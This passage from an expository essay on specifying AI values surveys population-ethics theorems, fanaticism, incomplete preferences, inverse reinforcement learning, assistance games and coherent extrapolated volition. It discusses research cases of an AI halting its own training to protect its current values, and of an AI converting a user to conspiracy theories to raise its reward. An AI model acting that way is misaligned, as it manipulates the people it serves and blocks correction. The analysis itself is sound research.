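| Weak Non-Sadism | For some number of people with bad enough lives, adding any number of people with good lives is at least as good as adding them. | Adding people in misery, however many and however miserable, may be better than adding people with lives worth living. |
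| Weak Quality Addition | Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives plus any number of barely good ones. | Enough barely good lives may make up for any amount of terrible suffering and outrank any number of excellent lives. |

Total utilitarians give up Weak Quality Addition. The proof uses five worlds and shows that the conditions imply a circular ranking of them. In the table below, welfare 1 is the lowest level at which life is worth living, and 2 and 3 are the next two levels.

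| World | Who lives in it | Why it is at least as good as the world below |
|---|---|---|
| V | Many people with excellent lives, some in torment | Lifting the tormented to level 3 is not worth reducing many excellent lives to level 3. |
| W | Fewer excellent lives, the rest at level 3 | Excellent lives are a better addition than any number of lives at level 3. |
| X | A vast population, all at level 3 | Everyone is better off than anyone in Y, so X is strictly better. |
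| Y | Equally many people, at levels 1 and 2 | Levelling helps a vast number of people at the expense of a few. |
| Z | All the excellent lives from V, and a vast number at level 1 | Z leads back to V: adding people with good lives is at least as good as adding people in torment. |

Any ranking that met all five of Arrhenius's conditions would have to place World V above itself, so no such ranking exists. Knowing more about people's welfare would not help, since the result holds even if we can measure everyone's welfare exactly and compare it between people. The theorem also covers rankings that leave some pairs of worlds unranked, because it does not assume completeness.

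The proof assumes that "better than" is transitive, so one could avoid its conclusion by holding that it sometimes isn't. Arrhenius replies that the theorem has a counterpart about what people ought to choose, which does not assume transitivity. In that version, the conditions forbid every available option.

Another way to avoid the conflict is to deny that any finite series of slight changes leads from a terrible life to a wonderful one. If excellent lives differ in kind from barely good ones, no number of barely good lives has to add up to an excellent one, and small trade-offs no longer connect the two. But almost every real decision involves the probabilities of outcomes, which do change by small steps. The same sort of trade-off can therefore arise between how good an outcome is and how likely it is.

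### Steps that each look reasonable

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin found similar chains in cases that involve only one person. A typical one starts with a year of agony. Most people would say that a slightly milder pain lasting ten times as long is worse, and that a still milder one lasting ten times as long again is worse than that. The chain eventually reaches a mild headache that lasts for an extremely long time. If "worse than" is transitive, the headache is worse than the year of agony, which many people refuse to believe. Philosophers call these spectrum arguments. Rachels and Temkin have suggested that "better than" is not transitive, though Arrhenius reports that Temkin feared this might leave no rational basis for choosing between almost any options.

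Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) turns such a chain into a series of decisions. Doctors have fitted a man with a pain-causing device that has settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting and collect $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week it seems reasonable to take the money. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0.

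A quick objection to this assumes that the harm of each step has a definite dollar value and that these values add up. If the pain at 1,000 is bad enough to outweigh $10 million, then at least one of the thousand steps must do more than $10,000 worth of harm, even if the man can't feel which. But those assumptions are much of what the puzzle puts in doubt. Quinn's own answer was that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it when the next $10,000 looks tempting.

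If an AI consults only the man's preference between each setting and the next, it will turn the device up to 1,000. If it instead asks him to compare 1,000 with 0, it will leave the device off. In both cases the AI has read his preferences correctly, but it doesn't give him what he most plausibly wants, which is some money for a little pain.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years that works with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After about 690 swaps, the ticket has about a 50% chance of working. After 50,000, it is worth $10^{50{,}000}$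 years but has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working, and the person dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas proved that every theory of how to value risky options has one of three unpleasant features: it is reckless, it is timid, or it violates transitivity. On a reckless theory, for any sure benefit and any probability, however tiny, some prize is large enough to make the long shot better. On a timid theory, there is a point at which no increase in the prize makes up for a slight drop in its probability.

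For someone who maximises expected value, the choice between recklessness and timidity depends on whether value has an upper limit. If it has no limit, some prize is always worth more than a million times the sure thing, so a one-in-a-million chance of that prize has higher expected value. If it has a limit, the dying person should stop once a ticket's prize is within 0.1% of the maximum, because no better prize could make up for the next drop in probability. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that there is such a limit even for years of one person's happy life, and find one even less plausible for other goods. They are especially sceptical that further years of suffering ever stop adding much badness.

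Recklessness is nearly the same as what other philosophers call fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative research with a tiny chance of producing an astronomical amount of good. According to fanaticism, funding the research is better if the possible good is large enough.

Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson argues that avoiding it is worse. One problem is that a non-fanatic's decisions can depend on remote events that nobody can affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. If the total value of the world has a limit, how much another happy life adds depends on how close the world already is to that limit. That depends partly on how many ancient Egyptians had happy lives, so a donor might need archaeological evidence to choose a charity.

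Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, reply that people can reasonably refuse one of the trades the argument depends on. Their article *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) criticises standard decision theories for not letting attitudes to risk vary with the stakes. If attitudes to risk may vary in this way, someone could accept the devil's early offers and become more cautious as the prize grows. That is timidity, but on their view it is reasonable and doesn't require an upper limit on how good the prizes are. This is a fair reply to the claim that rationality requires fanaticism, but it is less help to someone writing a specification, who would still have to say how cautious the AI should be at each level of stakes.

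A blanket rule against fanaticism fails as well. Tarsney shows in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that it conflicts with three very weak principles: preferences should not run in a circle, a better sure outcome is preferable to a worse one, and any outcome could be better or worse than it is. Suppose someone follows the rule by always preferring a sure extra year of happy life to any change, however large, in what happens with a one-in-a-thousand chance. They will draw one of 1,000 tickets, each worth 1,000 years of happy life. They would prefer the draw if every ticket gained a year and ticket 1 lost 1,000 years. They would also prefer to repeat the change with ticket 2 taking the loss, then ticket 3, and so on through all the tickets. By the end, each ticket has gained 1,000 years and lost 1,000 years, so their preferences have led them in a circle back to the original draw.

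Tarsney (2026) concludes in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and excludes only the most sweeping views on either side. If so, people can disagree about these risks without anyone reasoning badly, and whoever specifies an AI's aim has to choose one of the permitted attitudes for it.

Uncertainty about morality can also lead to fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes an imaginary agent that gives a 1% chance to a theory on which one action scores −10,000 and another −1,000. If the agent weights each theory's scores by its probability, that theory contributes a difference of 90 points. The theories that share the other 99% would have to favour the first action by more than 90 points on average to outweigh it. Choosing the action with the highest median score always prevents such an improbable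 theory from dominating the choice, and dropping the most extreme scores before averaging sometimes does. But choosing by the median can mean ignoring a 40% chance that an action is monstrous.

### Does this rule out a utility function?

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued from such results that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have utility functions. A utility function ranks populations in a single order, which must violate at least one of the principles in theorems like Arrhenius's, all of which people hold strongly. Eckersley thinks that learning the function from human judgements would not help, because the people judging hold the same conflicting principles.

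Eckersley would instead make the AI's objective uncertain, for example by letting it leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. If a theorem forces the ranking of worlds into a circle, at least two of the links must become gaps. With only one gap, the remaining links would still rank the worlds on either side of it by transitivity, in the opposite direction to the link that was removed. This is consistent with what Arrhenius proved, because incompleteness escapes the theorem only by giving up at least two of the required comparisons, although leaving a pair unranked is a milder failure than ranking it the wrong way round.

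The other way is to give the AI probabilities for which of two outcomes is better. Eckersley proved that for a circle of $n$ worlds, at least one link must have a probability of $1/n$ or more of being wrong. Every complete ranking breaks at least one link, so the probabilities of breaking the links add up to at least 1 and cannot all be below $1/n$. For the five worlds in Arrhenius's proof, the AI must give at least one of the required comparisons a 20% or higher chance of being violated.

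How much this achieves depends on how the AI acts on its uncertainty. In the best case, each of the five links has an 80% chance of being right. An AI that compares two worlds at a time and follows the more likely ranking will then go round the circle and end up where it started. If it instead gives each possible ranking numerical scores and maximises the average score, it has a utility function again. Eckersley suggests other rules, such as taking the action most likely to be best when it leads by a clear margin and asking for supervision otherwise. Most of the protection comes from these rules, and an AI could follow a rule about asking for supervision even if its objective were a single ranking.

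The theorems show that every utility function has at least one verdict that most people dislike, but they give no reason to think that every utility function is unacceptable. Whether such a verdict matters depends on how bad it is and whether the AI would ever act on it. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would not try to disempower others, except those who probably threatened a wide range of objectives. The paper doesn't prove this, and an agent unsure whether to build schools or hospitals could still have a reason to take everybody's money, since money is useful for building either.

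*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes a more sweeping argument, starting from value pluralism, the view associated with Isaiah Berlin that values such as liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty have no common measure, so some conflicts between them cannot be resolved without real loss. If that is right, no utility function can represent human values completely, because a utility function ranks every pair of outcomes. Whoever builds one has to impose arbitrary weights, let the ordering shift with the context, or leave some values out.

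Spizzirri expects the reply that an AI could work with an incomplete ranking and rule out only the options that are worse than another option. But the AI still has to act, just as a content moderator balancing free expression against users' safety has to either remove a post or leave it up. When several options remain, the AI must weigh the values after all, pick arbitrarily, or refer the decision to a human, which won't work if there are too many decisions.

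The weak point in Spizzirri's objection is the step from acting to ranking. Someone can become a nurse instead of a teacher without thinking that nursing is better. If pluralists are right that neither option is better, neither choice is a mistake about values, and an AI that picks one arbitrarily hasn't misrepresented anything. The objection has more force when an AI makes millions of such choices. A moderation system that breaks every tie in favour of safety has a policy about free expression, even if nobody intended one.

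Spizzirri adds two claims to pluralism: that facts about behaviour cannot establish what people ought to value, and that an AI's own effects on the world will make any fixed description of values out of date. Spizzirri concludes that there is a limit to what specifications can achieve, but does not call them useless. Pluralism alone supports the narrower conclusion that a single complete ranking will settle some questions that human values leave open.

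### Accepting a verdict or distrusting it

Many philosophers would accept one of the unwelcome verdicts. Arrhenius lists several who accept the Repugnant Conclusion. This avoids Parfit's paradox but not Arrhenius's theorem, so to have a coherent ranking they must also accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion or give up one of the theorem's other conditions. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI while experts disagree so much about which condition to drop.

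For ordinary policy the disagreement may hardly matter. *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics* raises the possibility that, given the facts about climate change, all the rival theories recommend the same policy. An extreme optimiser has far more options than a government, so the theories are more likely to disagree about which is best. An optimiser that accepted the Repugnant Conclusion would still not necessarily fill the universe with barely good lives. With fixed resources, a total utilitarian optimiser would create whichever lives produced the most total welfare, and those might be a smaller number of excellent lives. Whether people would hate the result therefore depends partly on how many resources it takes to make a life better, which is a question of technology rather than ethics.

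Others doubt that reactions to such cases are evidence of anything. Nobody can picture 65.5 trillion people, and Barrett notes in *In Defence of Moderation* that defenders of fanaticism point out how badly people think about small probabilities. Another reason for caution is that the philosophers' answers to trolley problems changed with wording and order. Barrett replies that the conviction that fanaticism is wrong gets stronger with reflection, which would be surprising if it were only a first impression produced by bias.

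If intuitions about extreme cases are unreliable, the intuitions behind the general principles may be too, because people formed them by thinking about ordinary cases. For example, the principle that adding a happy person can't make things worse is easy to believe when the case is one baby in one family. Rejecting the verdicts about extreme cases while keeping the principles therefore needs a separate defence. Without those verdicts, a specification would also lose its most direct check in the situations that an extreme optimiser is likely to bring about.

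### Leaving some options unranked

The remaining reply is that the conflicts are real and an accurate ranking has gaps. This blocks Parfit's argument. Suppose that adding a billion people at welfare 40 makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. Levelling everyone at 75 improves on the enlarged world, but that doesn't settle whether the result is better than the original. A person can say the same in every round and still consistently hold that the first world is better than the last. Eckersley mentions a theory of John Broome's with this kind of gap, in which it is vague how good a life has to be for adding it to improve the world.

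The philosopher Ruth Chang has helped explain how one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. Suppose a career in law and a career in music seem so different that neither is better. If they were equal, raising the lawyer's salary by $100 would make law better. For many people it wouldn't, so the careers were not equal.

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argues that such options are comparable, and calls them "on a par". She compares Mozart with Michelangelo and with a terrible sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, leading from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. It seems unlikely that one small improvement could make a sculptor who was comparable with Mozart incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable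 too. Readers who distrust arguments by small steps because of the self-torturer case may resist this one. The distinction between parity and incomparability makes little immediate difference to a specification, because no single number can represent either.

A set of utility functions can represent an incomplete ranking of options. The AI prefers one option to another only if every function in the set scores it higher, and it leaves the pair unranked if the functions disagree. It must not treat unranked options as equally good. If a law career were exactly as good as a music career, and the music career exactly as good as the law career plus $100, then the law career would be exactly as good with the $100 as without it, and the AI would be indifferent to free money.

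Incomplete preferences can also expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts but that leaves it worse off. Suppose an AI running a city's budget has no preference between a new hospital and a new school, even if the hospital comes with $1 million less for equipment. It starts with a plan for the fully equipped hospital, agrees to swap it for the school, and then agrees to swap the school for the hospital with less equipment. The AI had no objection to either swap, but the city ends up with the same hospital and $1 million less for equipment.

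*Money-Pump Arguments* uses cases like this to argue that rational preferences must be complete. The money pump works only if the AI ignores what it has already given up. It could instead follow a rule of never accepting an option worse than one it has previously turned down. After trading the fully equipped hospital for the school, it would refuse to trade the school for the worse-equipped hospital.

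Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* builds on this kind of reply. Thornley points out that none of the theorems people often cite, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, proves that an agent will sometimes follow a plan worse than another available one if it does not maximise expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem only describes agents whose preferences meet the four conditions. Showing that other agents risk losses takes a money-pump argument, with extra assumptions about how the agent makes a series of choices. An agent with incomplete preferences can reject those assumptions.

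An AI that accepts a trade only when it strictly prefers what it would get is protected from the hospital pump, but it can miss improvements. Suppose the city can exchange the hospital for the school, and then the school for a hospital with $1 million more for equipment. The AI will turn down the first trade because it doesn't strictly prefer the school, so it will never get the better hospital. To avoid this, it has to look ahead, discard every plan whose result is worse than another plan's, and stick to one of the rest, much as Quinn advised the self-torturer to do.

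So an agent can act on an incomplete ranking without being open to exploitation, provided that it remembers and plans. But the gaps in its ranking tend to close as it acts. Once the AI has swapped the hospital for the school and refuses to swap back for anything less than a fully equipped hospital, it behaves as if it ranked the school above the poorer hospital. If the offers had come in a different order, it might have behaved as if it had the opposite ranking. Over a long enough series of decisions, an AI that began with an accurate record of what people leave unsettled could settle much of it according to the order in which its options came up. Anyone who controlled that order could then influence what the AI pursued.

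## Inferring a person's values from behaviour

The AI running the city's budget began with an accurate record of what people prefer and what they leave unsettled. Nobody has such a record for a real person, so a machine would have to infer one, which researchers call value learning. Soares compares this to recognising cats in a video, which people can train a system to do even though nobody can write down a rule that picks out every cat. But the system can learn the wrong distinction. In an old story about machine learning, a system trained to spot tanks hidden in photographs of woods failed on new pictures because it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. An AI trained on outcomes that people label good or bad could make the same mistake. If every happy-looking thing in the examples is a real person, the AI has no evidence about whether animatronic figures count.

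Behaviour offers far more evidence than labels do. Steinhardt and Evans point out that almost any record of what people do, including website logs, videos and history books, could in principle be useful. But an AI would still have to infer what people wanted from what they did.

### From choices to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward function, which scores each step it takes, and learns behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's behaviour and tries to infer the reward function that the person is pursuing.

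The designer first describes the states the person can be in, the actions open to them and where each action leads. For a driver, the states might be positions of the car, and the actions might be movements of the steering wheel. The designer then assumes a rule for how someone with a given reward function would choose. Finally, the algorithm starts with a probability for each possible reward function and raises the probability of those that would have made the observed choices likely.

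Designers usually assume that people choose well but not perfectly. On the standard rule, the probability that someone picks option $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta R(b)}},$$

where $R(a)$ is the reward from $a$, the sum runs over all the options, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Suppose a woman gets a reward of 2 from coffee and 1 from tea. If $\beta$ is 1, she picks coffee with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73%. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and at $\beta = 5$ she picks coffee more than 99% of the time.

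Now suppose an AI doesn't know her tastes. It starts with even odds on coffee being better by 1 or tea being better by 1, and then it sees her drink three coffees. If it assumes that $\beta$ is 1, each cup multiplies the odds in favour of coffee by $e$, so the odds are now about 20 to 1. If it assumes that $\beta$ is 3, the same three cups bring the odds to about 8,000 to 1. If she prefers tea but the office has run out of it, an AI that assumes $\beta$ is 3 will be almost certain, wrongly, that she prefers coffee.

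Random errors average out over many choices, so they are easier to handle than errors that all run in one direction. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the harder case with Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. A fully rational person would do it at once or never. An algorithm that assumes she is rational apart from random noise therefore becomes very confident after six days that she hardly cares about the paper. When she finally writes it, the algorithm attributes the whole episode to noise and is almost as uncertain about how much she cares as it was at the start. A second algorithm that allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present never concludes that she doesn't care.

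An algorithm can also infer the wrong values if it is wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they wanted a walk. Even accurate predictions don't guarantee that an algorithm has inferred the right values. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something on day 100, an algorithm that models them as enjoying boring work will predict 99% of their days correctly. One that identifies the goal but gets a few details wrong could predict fewer days correctly.

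### The same behaviour, opposite values

The algorithm that inferred Alice's values correctly did so because its designers already knew about procrastination. People make many other kinds of error, so ideally an AI would learn both the errors and the values from behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an AI can't separate the two using behaviour alone.

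"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) divides a person into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever procedure, biases included, turns that reward function into behaviour. Its first result, which is almost trivial, is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. For example, a man who makes coffee every morning and about once a week leaves it until it is cold may want hot coffee every day and sometimes forget it, or he may want cold coffee once a week and plan perfectly.

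| What he wants | How he chooses | How to help him |
|---|---|---|
| Hot coffee | Sensibly, with lapses of memory | Remind him about the cup |
| Exactly what he does, cold cups included | Perfectly | Let him carry on |
| The opposite of everything he does | As badly as possible | Stop him making coffee |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | It makes no difference |
| To avoid hot coffee | Against his own interests, with lapses | Let every cup go cold |

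All five accounts make the same predictions about his mornings. Watching him for longer would not help to choose between them, because the proof already assumes the AI knows what he would do in every possible situation.

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the account. Every account has to reproduce the man's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program that describes only the behaviour. The second, third and fourth accounts add only a line or two to that program, so they are among the simplest possible. The fifth takes the first and reverses both the reward and the planner, which adds little more than two minus signs. An AI therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether the man loves hot coffee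 or hates it.

The sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it also has to specify which acts were mistakes. For the experiment where students' social security numbers influenced their bids, it would have to include how far the number shifted each student's bid for each product. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer but don't prove it, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible account. The result about minus signs doesn't depend on this claim.

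Modest assumptions would rule out most of the accounts in the table. If people choose better than chance in simple matters, the third and fifth accounts are wrong. If a man who swears at a cold cup wanted a hot one, the second and fourth are wrong too. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because the assumptions state what counts as a mistake, which no observation can establish. They see the theorem as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

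The Allais experiments show why the choice of assumption matters. Some people kept violating the independence axiom after reading the argument for it. An AI that treats those choices as errors will take different risks on their behalf from one that treats the same choices as preferences.

Observing someone's brain activity as well as their behaviour might help us infer their values. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand against Bob, who is playing with great confidence, and she calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and be calling because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and be calling because his confidence suggests that he has the better cards. Her call fits both aims, even though they are opposites in this hand. We could tell which aim she had if we could see whether she reasoned from the cards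 or from Bob's behaviour. But we would first have to work out which activity in her brain represents the cards, and that also requires assumptions.

Value learning may still be possible. People infer what others want all the time and often agree about it, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. The theorem rules out an AI that learns values from behaviour without such assumptions, but not one that starts with the assumptions people share. Those assumptions give no guidance, however, where people disagree about what is a mistake. As a middle course, researchers have tried to learn people's goals and their errors at the same time, an attempt the AI researcher Rohin Shah discussed in an interview with Filan (2020).

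### Doing better than the person

An AI that only had to copy people could ignore the difference between their values and their mistakes. Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* defines the term as the harder task of learning from behaviour a utility function that captures what people care about, so that an AI could optimise it and make the world better than people could by themselves. To find out whether behaviour contains enough information for this, Shah assumes unlimited computing power and data. He even lets the AI put someone in any simulated environment, with false memories of how they got there, and see what they do.

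In the discussion below the post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on AI safety, objected that a person with different memories may be a different person with different values. If so, the simulated lives would not imply a single utility function. Shah suggested treating a person's real memories up to now as part of who they are. This sets a fixed starting point, but he conceded that the person's considered goals could still depend on which arguments they happened to hear first.

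Deciding what to correct is harder. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He writes that even then, finding a reasonable approximation to what the person wants is a wide-open problem.

A better model of a person doesn't help an AI to outdo them. An AI that models a chess player perfectly will reproduce the player's blunders too. To play better, it has to know which moves were blunders, so it needs a model of the player's errors. In Christiano's words, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." In chess, the rules define winning. Simple error models work for tasks such as driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

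An AI also can't learn the error model by adjusting it until its predictions improve, because a model can predict an act perfectly without classifying it as a mistake. Asking what the brain is really optimising doesn't solve this either. Christiano thinks the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which most people don't want an AI to maximise for them.

Dai proposed that the AI should first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then learn the values from lives of that kind. Shah pointed out that this is itself an error model, because it assumes that people can be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. Dai agreed that the assumption was false in his case. He said he wants to be free from manipulation only because he doesn't know how to let an AI safely argue with him about his values.

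Stuart Armstrong has proposed building in the assumptions openly. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes a scheme in which the AI does most of the inferring, but people supply the definitions, the method of learning and the procedure for combining the results. The scheme starts from partial preferences, which are judgements about small imagined situations in which few things vary. For example, a woman may prefer a quiet evening to a painful conversation, and having friends to being alone, but she has probably never compared a life with few painful conversations to a life with many friends. The synthesis has to fill that gap and weigh judgements that conflict. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong tries the procedure on a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. The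 procedure also takes into account the agent's meta-preferences, which are preferences about its own preferences.

This approach addresses the inconsistency that psychologists find, because it doesn't assume that the person already has a finished utility function. But the result depends on the procedure. Several utility functions may be equally consistent, as with the cycle through freedom, safety and comfort, and different weights will select different ones. The woman's meta-preferences, such as a wish to care less about awkwardness, might settle some of the weights, but someone still has to decide how much the meta-preferences count.

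### An AI that stays uncertain

All these methods produce a finished reward function for the AI to optimise. In an assistance game, the AI instead remains uncertain about the person's reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, determined by the human's reward function. Only the human knows that function, so both have a reason to help the robot learn it. The shared payoff also means that a robot that sees someone reach for coffee each morning learns to make them coffee, instead of learning to want coffee itself.

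In their worked example, the human values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so staples are slightly more valuable. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot can tell only that $\theta$ is below a half, so it uses an average estimate of 0.25 and makes 90 staples. These are worth $90 \times 0.51 = 45.9$, whereas 50 of each would be worth 50. The human does better to make one of each. This loses 0.02 at first, but the robot concludes that the two items are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, which is worth 4.1 more than 90 staples.

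A person who is teaching a robot will sometimes deliberately choose what they like less, so a robot that assumes every choice shows what the person prefers has the wrong model of that person. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots moved around a grid in which some places were worth more than others. The robots learned more from a demonstrator who toured the good places than from one who went straight to the best place and stayed there.

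Someone who keeps to the pavement may be showing a robot that the grass is off limits, or may just be walking somewhere. A robot designed to treat behaviour as teaching will infer too much from an ordinary walk, while one designed to treat it as ordinary action will infer too little from a lesson. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that in any game with shared payoffs, a robot does worse when it makes the first mistake than when it makes the second.

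*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measured the effect of such errors in a simulated kitchen, where a human and a robot had to prepare the recipe the human had in mind. When the simulated human chose actions that would inform the robot, the pair made the right dish at least 75% of the time with each of the four models of the human that the robot used. When the human acted as if alone and made random slips, the pair succeeded only 36% of the time if the robot expected a perfectly rational teacher. Even with the correct model they succeeded 48% of the time, because the robot could learn less from this human's actions.

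A robot that isn't sure what someone wants has a reason to ask before it does anything drastic, but this protects people only while the robot remains uncertain. Evidence reduces its uncertainty even if it misinterprets that evidence. The AI that was 8,000 to 1 sure about coffee would have little reason to ask. A robot also can't learn a reward function that its designers left off the list of possibilities. One assumption that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built into the list is that $\theta$ never changes.

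### When the AI can change what it is learning

People's values change, and an AI that spends years with someone will affect how they change. This is a problem for the instruction "do what I want", because the AI could satisfy it by persuading the person to want something easier. A paperclip maximiser would resist any change to its goal, but the same stability would not prevent this, because the goal of satisfying whatever the person wants stays the same when those wants change. If the AI can bring about any of several sets of wants, "what I want" no longer specifies a single target, and the AI's choice determines which set it ends up satisfying.

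An AI with an unfinished set of values may also interfere with its own learning. Soares describes a system that currently rates smiling animatronic figures highly and predicts that more training data would lower the rating. Stopping the training would therefore serve its current values. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) argues that designers can remove this incentive completely if the AI assigns probabilities to possible utility functions. This prevents the AI from tampering with evidence about a person's values, but does not address a real change in those values.

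*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models such changes by letting the AI's actions alter the person's reward function. In its main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first round, which gives a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later round gives a reward of 100. Three rounds total $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$, so an AI that maximises the sum of Bob's rewards, each judged by his values at the time, will convert him if it plans at least three rounds ahead. Recommendation systems that learn to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

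Bob's new self approves of everything the AI did, so whether the AI served him well depends on which version of him judges it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to that question.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making them easier to please. |
| The person at the end | The AI may do anything to them that they will approve of later. |
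| The person at the start | The AI holds them to views they would have outgrown. |
| The person they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them become anything better, and may still influence them. |
| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of their preferences alone | The AI may be able to do almost nothing. |
| The person now, with no thought for later | The AI offers clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints afterwards. |
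| One privileged version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version. |
| Every version the person could become | Often all of them accept only an AI that does nothing. |

An AI that judges outcomes by what a person wanted at the start can make that person miserable. This standard still looks safest, because the AI gains nothing merely by giving the person new wants. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem by adapting Parfit's case of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. If an AI spurs him on and he becomes one, he will hate it. An AI that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he is.

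The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The AI may influence a person only if every version of that person it could bring about finds the result at least as good as the result of the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test, because his original self objects to the conspiracy theories.

The numbers in Bob's story would also fit a man who hates his first opera but comes to love opera later. Many people would want an AI to take him to a second one. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics can be identical for welcome influence and for manipulation, so an AI can't distinguish them from the reward functions alone. They nevertheless say they are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

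If an AI served only what people wanted on the day it started, "what I want" would have a definite meaning again, but people would have had few considered views that day about technologies that did not yet exist, and the AI would ignore any later change of mind. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that an AI should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent those values from changing legitimately.

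Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will influence what people want and try to set limits on how it does so. As evidence that systems already have this influence, they cite an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users and changed the emotions the users expressed. That shows an effect on mood, which is very different from an effect on values. They also draw on Slovic's view that people construct preferences when someone asks for them. If that is right, an AI influences people's preferences even if it only asks what they are.

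They would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only within five constraints:

- It should not set the person's short-term wants against their deeper values.
- The person should still endorse what happened when they look back on it.
- It should not shift their preferences too far or too fast, compared with how those preferences would have developed under some baseline.
- It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
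- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

If the conspiracy theories are false, the fourth constraint protects Bob without requiring us to decide which Bob is the real one. The second constraint doesn't protect him, because he endorses his conversion afterwards. It has the same flaw as judging a change by the views of the person it produces, so it has to be combined with the other constraints.

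The third constraint depends on the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline varies with the setting, and for an AI tutor they suggest a human tutor. They concede that using no intervention as the baseline works badly when a person's preferences were already moving in a harmful direction. Without the AI, someone with an addiction may go on wanting the drug, so a limit meant to prevent manipulation would also limit how far the AI could help them stop.

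## Working out what a person would want after reflection

Someone with an addiction may want the drug and also wish that they didn't. An AI that aims to satisfy people's current desires has no way to choose between the two. Idealisation offers a way to choose by replacing what a person wants now with what they would want if they were better informed and more reflective. The best-known attempt to make this the aim of a superintelligence is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), from Yudkowsky's 2004 paper. CEV covers all of humanity, but the AI has to begin with individual minds, and much of the difficulty already arises with a single person.

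### From a request to a volition

In Yudkowsky's paper, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, since Fred chose box A only because he guessed that it held the diamond.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to write, uses a more everyday example. A friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the fridge, but the fridge has lemonade and no orange juice. You predict that your friend would ask for lemonade if they knew this, so you bring that. You have changed one belief in your model of your friend's mind and predicted what they would then want.

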